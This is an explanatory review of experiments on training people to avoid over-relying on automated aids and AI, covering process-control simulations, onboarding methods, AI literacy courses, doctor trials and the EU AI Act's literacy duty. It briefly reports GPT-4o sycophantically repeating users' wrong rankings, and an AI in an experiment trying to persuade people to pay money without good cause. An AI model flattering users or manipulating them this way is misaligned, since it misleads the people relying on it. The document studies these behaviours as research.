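Trainers can describe a system's failures to people or let them experience those failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches at the Berlin Institute of Technology. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair.

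All the students first practised finding and repairing faults by hand. The researchers then warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group but missed two for the other. The experimenter gave the second group feedback to make sure they noticed the misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

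| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice in which the aid missed faults greatly reduced omission errors the first time it missed one after training. By the second miss, the untrained group had caught up, presumably because they had learned from the first. The advantage of the training was that people could learn this before a real failure. That advantage should be larger in a hospital, where a nurse may never find out that the alert missed a patient and so may never learn from the miss as these students did.

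The training did not reduce commission errors. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students in each group accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the error had checked more thoroughly on the first nine faults, looking at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who were later fooled. But about a fifth of the students who made the error had looked at everything they needed to prove the aid wrong, so more checking alone wouldn't have prevented their mistake.

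An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the opposite pattern. Its trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Afterwards, they checked diagnoses more carefully than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing.

A later experiment compared both kinds of practice. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system. For one group the automation worked perfectly, for another it misdiagnosed faults, and for the third it missed them. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they received a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did. The groups started the test with different levels of trust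 in the automation, but these differences disappeared during it.

These experiments suggest that people treat a system's alarms and its diagnoses almost as separate tools. This is reasonable, because a system that misses some faults may still diagnose the ones it finds very well. But it also means that practice with one kind of failure does little to protect people against another. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training cover each function of a system and the ways it can fail. A nurse who has practised only with false alarms may still assume that a patient is safe when there is no alert, so the sepsis exercise needs to include missed cases too. Similarly, practice at spotting a chatbot's invented facts might not help a housing officer notice that a letter leaves something out, but these experiments didn't test that.

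### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. They knew about the Berlin experiments, because Manzey had worked on them. Whether the experiments contradict their conclusion depends on what "prevent" means.

The conclusion is well supported if it means that training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Both Berlin groups had been warned that the aid could fail, yet 80% of those who got only the warning missed the first silent failure. Even with practice, 18% missed it, and most of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The attention account of automation bias helps explain why a warning isn't enough, since a warning doesn't give people more time to check outputs or tell them which ones to check.

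But the conclusion is too strong if it means that training can't reduce automation bias. A fall from 80% to 18% is large, even in a small experiment. The percentages can't come from full groups of 11 or 12 people, so some results must be missing, but the difference was still statistically significant. The FAA result also suggests that telling people exactly where a tool is weak can help, although that experiment measured route quality and didn't count omission and commission errors separately.

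One possible objection is that practising with failures makes people more suspicious in general, which takes time from other work. In a hospital, for example, an extra check on one patient leaves less time for another. The Berlin students who experienced missed faults checked about a third more readings while nothing was wrong. The paper gives no results for their two side tasks, so we can't tell whether the extra checking made them worse at anything else.

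It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The Berlin students took the test on the same day as their training. In the 45-person experiment, the gap was a week, but a nurse might go months after training before encountering a rare failure.

### IntegrAI, an algorithm that writes the lessons

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had planted the failures. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, by Mozannar and colleagues at MIT and IBM, describes a method called IntegrAI for deciding what to teach people about a real system. It looks for situations where people use the AI when they shouldn't, or ignore it when they should use it.

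The method treats each decision as a choice about reliance. If *X* is the case and *A* is the AI's advice, the reliance function *R*(*X*, *A*) has three possible values:

- 0: ignore the AI and decide alone
- 1: use the AI's decision as it is
- 2: combine the AI's advice with your own judgement

The researchers used only the first two values and left the third for later work. They called people's existing habits *R*₀ and aimed to find a better rule, *R*, that people can understand and remember.

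The first step is to record what people do. In a task with road images, 25 people judged images on their own and then with an AI's help, while the researchers recorded their answers and whether they pressed a button to use the AI's answer. These records show where people or the AI did better, and whether people's reliance on the AI matched those differences.

The algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases, called regions, in which a different habit would prevent errors. To measure similarity, another model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. A region is everything within a certain distance of a central point. The gain from changing people's habits in a region *N* is

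*G*(*N*, *R*, *R*₀) = Σ [*l*(*yᵢ*, *dᵢ*) − *l*(*yᵢ*, *d′ᵢ*)]

where the sum runs over every case *i* in the region. Here *yᵢ* is the right answer, *dᵢ* is the decision people reach with their existing habits, and *d′ᵢ* is the decision they would reach by following the new rule. The loss *l* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the gain is simply the number of errors that the new rule would prevent. For example, suppose people get 18 of the 50 images in a region wrong, but would get only 5 wrong if they always used the AI's answer. The gain is 13, and "use the AI here" becomes a possible lesson.

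The algorithm adds one region at a time, and each must offer a minimum gain over those already found. It also favours regions that are neither too small nor too large and in which the same advice is right for most cases. A list of the AI's errors would produce different lessons, because teaching people about a failure gains nothing if they already ignore the AI in those cases.

Next, a language model writes a first description of each region from the captions of 15 images inside the region and 5 outside it. The algorithm then looks for the image outside the region that best matches the description and the image inside that matches it least. It adds both to the examples and asks for a new description. In one case, the region consisted of night-time highways without cars. The first description left out the absence of cars, because captions mention cars only when they are present. After the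 algorithm added a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model included the light traffic in its description.

Finally, people learn the regions through examples. A trainee judges an image with the AI's answer available, then learns whether they and the AI were right. The software shows a description of the larger group the image belongs to, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI for that group, and more examples. At the end, the trainee repeats any lesson they got wrong.

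In an earlier version of the method, trainees described the regions themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. IntegrAI therefore supplies the description.

### What happened when people took the lessons

The researchers tested IntegrAI on two tasks. In the first, participants judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Each main condition in the traffic-light test had 50 participants, who judged 20 images. Some participants also saw the recommendation for the relevant region on screen as they worked.

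| | Correct, traffic lights | Correct, questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% | Not tested |
| Lessons plus recommendations on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on the screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

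For traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (the paper's introduction says 5.2%). The *p*-value was 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons. Based on the standard errors, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 points. People who took the lessons used the AI's answer more often (25.5% of cases versus 16.5%), so the training didn't just make them warier. They also did better than either people or the AI alone.

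It is less certain that the regions themselves made the difference. The simpler lessons used regions from another algorithm and gave trainees feedback on examples without describing any region. These lessons didn't produce a statistically significant gain, which the researchers take as a sign that IntegrAI's benefit came from more than practice. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way.

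The algorithm may also describe a system's weaknesses poorly even when its advice is useful. The researchers tested this by simulating an AI and people with known strengths and weaknesses. For the road images, the regions IntegrAI found matched the real ones with a score of only 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. An organisation using the method would need to check a region on new cases before teaching it as a failure mode.

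For the multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no difference. The AI scored 20 points higher than people working alone, so using its answers was usually the right choice anyway. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, so participants may already have had most of the information the lessons could offer.

Everyone who worked with the AI, including those without lessons, had seen a card describing it. For the traffic-light task, the card gave the average accuracy of people (72%) and the AI (78%), along with the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image, such as those with more than five traffic lights (90%) and those with one to four (62%). The experiment therefore measured what the lessons added to a short written description, not how much the description itself helped.

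### Reminders at the moment of decision

On-screen reminders save people from having to remember a lesson, but the recommendations shown in the IntegrAI experiment didn't clearly help. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw only the recommendations scored 5 points lower than those who had neither recommendations nor lessons, though the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also took about six seconds longer per question.

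In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had somewhat better results with simple statements about an AI's accuracy. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a description whenever a case was of a type on which the AI did badly, for example that it was only 20% accurate on such cases.

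The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 cases the descriptions covered. People given the descriptions did better than people without AI by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did no better on satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. Their advantage over people who saw only the AI's answers wasn't statistically significant on any task.

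On one pair of woodpecker species, the descriptions worked as intended. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without an AI, because they trusted it on birds they could have told apart themselves, and the descriptions removed that harm. On hotel reviews, however, people did not improve significantly on the cases that had descriptions. They did better overall mainly because they followed the AI more on the cases without descriptions.

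That is surprising, because the AI was wrong about four of the five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who always chose the opposite of the AI's answer would have got those four right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions didn't tell people clearly enough what to do. A hospital that displays "only 1 in 11 of these alerts is correct" should therefore also tell the nurse what to do next.

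The descriptions changed what people did without changing how much they said they trusted the AI, which is another reason not to judge training by a trust questionnaire. The researchers also told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw.

A reminder can also be wrong, as Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Predictions*. They trained an AI to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right 80% of the time. They then trained a decision tree on the AI's mistakes to sort people into groups by how likely the AI was to be wrong about them. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether someone is over a certain age.

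The full tree was too complicated for users, so the researchers showed them only its conclusion, such as "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". They tested this on 272 people, split into five groups, and each person made 40 predictions.

| Information on the screen | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
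| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, and they scored only slightly above the 80% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's prediction. The decision tree did no better than the AI's own confidence score, which required no extra model.

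The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. The researchers had chosen these 8 cases so that the displayed accuracy or confidence was suitably low for half and misleadingly high for the other half. People who saw either figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to accept a wrong prediction when the figure was low, but more likely to accept one when it was high. Information about a system's weaknesses can therefore make people more vulnerable to errors the information doesn't cover. The decision tree distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones with only 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

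Behzad and colleagues gave participants feedback after every decision, which gave them many chances to learn when the figures were misleading. A nurse using a sepsis alert would have far fewer chances, so it is more important that the lesson warns about errors outside the failure cases it covers.

### Reading about a system or practising with it

Organisations with little time for training may have to choose between a written guide and hands-on practice. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared the two in a computer game. Each participant flew one surveillance aircraft while an AI flew another, and together they had to identify targets and the weapons some of them carried. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, so it made sense to give that job to the AI, whose aircraft could withstand more damage.

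Of the 60 participants, 20 read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and where it was strong or weak. Another 20 flew a practice round with the AI. The remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes each.

Both kinds of training made participants more likely to send the AI to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds. The untrained group had begun to do the same by the later rounds, much as the untrained Berlin students caught up after one missed fault. But the average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 points for those who read the document, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the untrained group.

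One reason is that people who read the document tended to be too cautious. Many left all the weapons to the AI and kept their own aircraft safe, which typically earned about 1,300 points. To score much higher, players had to take some risks themselves, although many who tried lost more points than they gained. Eight of the readers also said they needed a round or two before they could use the document.

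Participants who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own targets because they had already seen what it would do. But they understood less about how it made decisions, and they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and time to experiment freely. They didn't test that combination, but the Berlin results also support adding practice to a written warning.

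The game was very different from most workplaces. Participants were aged 18 to 39, nearly all had at some point played video games for more than five hours a week, and the AI followed fixed rules that a document could describe exactly. General knowledge about AI didn't seem to help the trained participants understand this one. On a three-question quiz about what it would do next, those with experience of AI or machine learning averaged 1.45 correct answers, compared with 2.11 for those without. The groups were small, but the researchers suspect that the experienced participants wrongly assumed this AI worked like other systems they knew.

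## Does general AI literacy training protect people from wrong advice?

General AI literacy training teaches people how a class of AI systems works and what mistakes it makes, without covering any particular deployment. A course on chatbots might explain that a language model writes by predicting likely next words, that it can invent facts, and that users should check its answers. An organisation can give everyone the same course without first measuring where its own system fails. The course also goes out of date more slowly than training on one system's errors, because a lesson about invented facts still applies after an update changes which facts a chatbot gets wrong.

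A general warning gives people few cues about which answers are wrong. A housing officer who knows that chatbots invent facts still has to work out whether a particular letter contains an invented fact. The course protects the officer only if they accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, so a trial has to measure both.

### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen pupils, chosen at random, read about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. This text took an average of 4.3 minutes to read. The other 17 read only a shorter, general introduction to ChatGPT.

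The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles designed for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a real answer from ChatGPT, and half of these answers were wrong. Pupils could either use ChatGPT's answer or solve the puzzle themselves. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers.

| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read the introduction only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
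| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Reliance slope | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The difference in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the increase in right answers rejected was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). The reliance slope, the measure used in the sepsis exercise, suggests that pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits were, if anything, worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

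The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the text's true effect on accepting wrong answers could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 13-point rise. The researchers also excluded five pupils who read the text in under 30 seconds, but a school's results would include pupils who skim it.

The text may have told pupils things they already knew. Those who read it reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits. They also didn't spend longer deciding whether to use its answers. Pupils who spent longer on wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of right answers, so extra thinking time wasn't clearly linked to better judgement.

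Earlier trials had more encouraging results. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that a short warning about an AI's poorer performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Unlike general advice to be careful, that warning gave people a cue for when the AI would do worse.

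Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues. Clinicians who said they weren't at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who were extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who know a lot about AI may also differ in other ways, such as their confidence in their own decisions, so this doesn't show that a course would have the same effect.

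### A two-hour workshop

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a longer and more practical kind of training at a French school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they also predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

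Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems unrelated to the workshop exercises. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts included everything the chatbot needed, while the other three left out something important and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. The pupils didn't know about this difference and had to decide whether to use each prompt or write their own.

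| | Workshop | No workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop seems to have taught pupils more than to distrust the chatbot. Their judgements of whether its answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers tended to get worse, but this didn't happen to pupils who had attended. Asking follow-up questions was associated with better final answers only in the workshop group.

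The training lasted two hours in one study and four minutes in the other, but the studies also differed in almost every other way, so length may not explain why only the longer training worked.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils in the analysis | 36, aged 18 or 19 | 116, aged 13 to 15 |
| Format | Reading alone | Explanation, discussion and practice |
| Comparison group | Read a shorter text | Had no workshop |
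| How pupils were divided | At random | By class timetable |
| Time between training and test | None | Two days |
| Main test | Whether to accept right and wrong answers | How to deal with incomplete prompts and poor answers |

Because whole classes either attended the workshop or didn't, some of the difference could come from their teachers or their ability in science. The analysis treated pupils as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

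Pupils could detect an incomplete prompt by comparing it with the problem on their worksheet, but a wrong solution to a maths puzzle may look complete. The workshop is therefore stronger evidence that training improves how people prompt a chatbot than that it protects them from confident, wrong advice.

Pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their understanding of it had almost no correlation with their final scores (*r* = 0.01), so a questionnaire would not have shown the improvement.

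### Lessons in writing prompts

An early sign that prompting advice might not protect people came from the 2023 experiment that popularised the term "jagged frontier". In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4, a model now long out of date. About half worked on creative and writing tasks, and those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results.

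The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed this task to be beyond GPT-4's ability by including interview details that changed what the figures meant. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those also given an overview of how to write prompts.

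The overview might have made people more willing to trust GPT-4's answers. But each group had only about 125 people, so the 10-point difference between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance. The evidence that using GPT-4 did harm on this task is much stronger than the evidence that the overview added to it.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested prompting advice aimed at one failure mode, sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before receiving the advice and twice after.

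All participants watched a video about AI literacy and sycophancy. Then 28 people learned general prompting techniques, and 32 learned techniques for countering sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

Neither group's final rankings became significantly more accurate. People who started with worse rankings also got worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their mistakes. After the lesson on sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to put a user's wrong items in exactly the same positions, but it didn't repeat significantly fewer of them. Even that improvement is uncertain, because on one measure GPT-4o had copied more from the group that got this lesson than from the other group before the training, so some of the drop could be a return to normal.

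This failure is hard for users to notice because the AI's mistakes match their own. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against their own opinion may take agreement as confirmation, when the chatbot has only repeated what they told it. A housing officer who mentions the wrong deadline in a prompt could likewise see it repeated in the answer and assume it is correct.

### Learning how models persuade people

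In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a short interactive tutorial did change people's decisions. Participants played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word in a sentence, imitating sample answers and choosing the answers people would prefer. The tutorial also showed them how models can use emotional appeals and personal information to persuade people. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

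Immediately afterwards, each of the 274 participants dealt with an AI that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money from them without a good cause, or recommended hotels and gave some priority. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, if half of the untrained people had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained ones would have been. The 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from about a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds.

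Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the tutorial may have made people harder to persuade in general. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($72 versus $63) and less to the AI without a good cause ($43 versus $61), which was the one sign that they distinguished between requests. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the number who paid in each situation was small.

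Refusing a request is also different from recognising a wrong answer. There was no correct amount to give to charity, so the experiment couldn't measure over-reliance and under-reliance as a test with right and wrong answers can. The experiment does show that general training can affect behaviour straight away, at least when the training covers the techniques people then encounter.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

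A much longer course didn't fully protect doctors from wrong advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran three randomised trials with doctors already trained in language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of them, conducted with 44 doctors in the summer of 2025. They had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

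The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wanted, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

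| | Original recommendations | Errors in three of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 28 points lower. The doctors didn't have to use the AI, but about 70% of them in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

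The trial shows that 20 hours of training isn't enough to prevent harm from wrong advice. But all the doctors had taken the training, so without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. The course halved the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points overall, but made no difference if they would have lost 14.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have misled the doctors. A mistaken colleague or a textbook error can also mislead a doctor, and no group in the trial received the same errors from another source. The trial therefore can't separate automation bias from the effect of any plausible mistake.

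The errors are just as dangerous to patients if a textbook could have caused them too, but the objection matters for choosing a remedy. Lessons about AI make sense if doctors are too trusting of AI in particular. If they are equally likely to accept a colleague's mistake, they may need more practice at testing any suggested diagnosis against the evidence.

People may also be poor judges of whether an AI has helped them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using it. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently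 not whether their answers had improved. Because every student attended the lecture, this study can't show the lecture's effect either.

### What trained doctors gain from a language model

Making doctors more suspicious could also do harm, because a language model can be very useful to them. In Qazi and colleagues' companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed up to six cases. All had received 20 hours of training, but only half had access to GPT-4o during the test. Those with access averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Both groups took about the same time per case.

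GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could use it. Unlike in the trial with deliberate errors, the larger problem here was probably that doctors underused good advice. But copying every answer wouldn't have produced the best result, because doctors beat the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed.

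An earlier American trial found much less benefit from access to a language model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors without first giving them a comparable course. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

One possible explanation is that the Pakistani doctors had learned to use the model better. But the American doctors without AI scored far higher than the Pakistani doctors without AI (74% versus 43%), so the Americans had less room to improve. The doctors, cases and scoring also differed. To isolate the effect of the course, researchers would have to give the same cases and model to trained and untrained doctors from the same population.

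### Warnings for individual cases

Doctors can't learn from general training which particular recommendation is wrong, but a warning beside each one might help them judge. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such warnings on 72 doctors who had all received AI training. The doctors assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

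Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. The second group's average reasoning score was 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Lahore University of Management Sciences described how the lights would work when it registered the trial. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, would each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The software would average the three ratings and compare the result with ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests:

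- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above ChatGPT's usual accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT gets 90% of standard test questions right. If the models rate a recommendation at 95%, 85% and 75%, the average is 85% and the light is red. If they rate it at 98%, 95% and 92%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. If one model rates it at 99%, the light can't be green, even if the other two rate it at 100%. The plan kept the standard safety warnings on screen when the light was green.

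Much like the failure cases in the one-page sepsis lesson, the lights gave doctors a reason to check particular recommendations more carefully. But the software had to detect the problem, so doctors didn't have to remember a rule. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so we don't know how much each contributed. It also had no untrained group, and warnings might help untrained doctors more or less than trained ones.

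The lights may work less well on a model's natural mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models, or even the same one, could probably recognise many of them. But models that learned from similar text may share a misconception and all be confident in a wrong answer. In the income-prediction experiment described in the previous section, misleadingly high confidence figures made people more likely to accept wrong predictions, and a wrong green light could have the same effect.

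A permanent reminder that an AI can err gives doctors no reason to check one answer more carefully than another. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the standard disclaimer in a randomised experiment and found that it failed (*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). However, Puppart and Aru cite a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which explicit reminders to verify an AI's output reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

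### A trial that could settle the question

To measure the effect of general training, researchers would need to randomly assign operators to either the training or an equally long course on something else, such as note-taking. The comparison would show whether any benefit came from the AI lessons or simply from taking a course. If the operators were nurses who might share what they learned with others on their ward, researchers could randomly assign whole wards instead, but they would need many wards and an analysis that accounted for the grouping.

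A third group could receive system-specific training for the same number of hours. In the experiments in the previous section, practice with missed faults greatly reduced the first miss after training, but the researchers had planted the failures, whereas a hospital would have to find its own system's failure modes. Comparing the groups would show whether that extra work was worthwhile. To answer the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, some people in each group could receive the same wrong advice attributed to a human colleague.

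The AI would also have to make errors about as often as it does in real use. In the Estonian trial and the trial of warning lights, half of the advice was wrong. This lets researchers see many responses to errors in a short test, but it understates how many right answers people would reject through unnecessary caution. Suppose the Estonian pupils accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates with a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, pupils who had read about its limits would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones than the others and reject about 170 more right ones. Their behaviour might change with a more reliable chatbot, which is another reason to run the test at a realistic error rate.

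Realistic error rates require a much larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 40%, the standard calculation for the number of wrong outputs in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

If 5% of outputs are wrong, each group has to review about 7,680 outputs. With 100 operators per group, each would review about 77, which is manageable over several weeks of ordinary work. The required number would be higher, because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's limits saw only 76 wrong answers in total.

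Researchers could use stored cases with known outcomes and the AI's own mistakes, so that no patient would be at risk and they wouldn't have to invent errors. They should record over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and how long each decision takes. Decisions are better evidence than intentions. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested short lessons for Australian adults by asking participants whether they intended to put various health questions to ChatGPT. That can show whether a lesson affects when people plan to use a chatbot, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer.

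Finally, the researchers should retest everyone after several months, without reminding them of the training. The trials with pupils and the persuasion experiment tested people within two days, but a nurse may go months before meeting a serious AI error. The comparison group should take the AI course only after this final test, and the researchers should use the same version of the system throughout, so that an update can't make the training look more or less effective than it was.

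## What training does the law require?

European law began to require AI training before researchers had established what kind works. The requirement, Article 4 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers most organisations that develop AI or use it at work. Lawmakers weakened it in July 2026. The Act also has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including a duty to train the people who oversee them, but these rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

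### The duty to support AI literacy

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* records that Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. The duty covered their staff and anyone else who operated AI on their behalf, such as contractors. Organisations had to consider what these people already knew, the context in which they would use the system, and the people it would affect.

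The Act required employers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, but never defined that level. The European Commission's *EU Commission AI Literacy Questions and Answers* added that employers didn't have to measure what their employees knew, so they didn't have to find out whether staff had reached it. The law firm CMS advised companies to keep records of their training sessions, and noted that they didn't need a formal certificate (CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*).

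In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the duty on companies altogether. The wording then changed twice more.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, to their best extent |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take measures |
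| Parliament's position, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to help improve AI literacy |
| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that a one-size-fits-all duty was ineffective and particularly burdened smaller companies. It stressed that deployers of high-risk systems would still have to train people. The Council, which represents national governments, largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a package of amendments that kept a duty on companies (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

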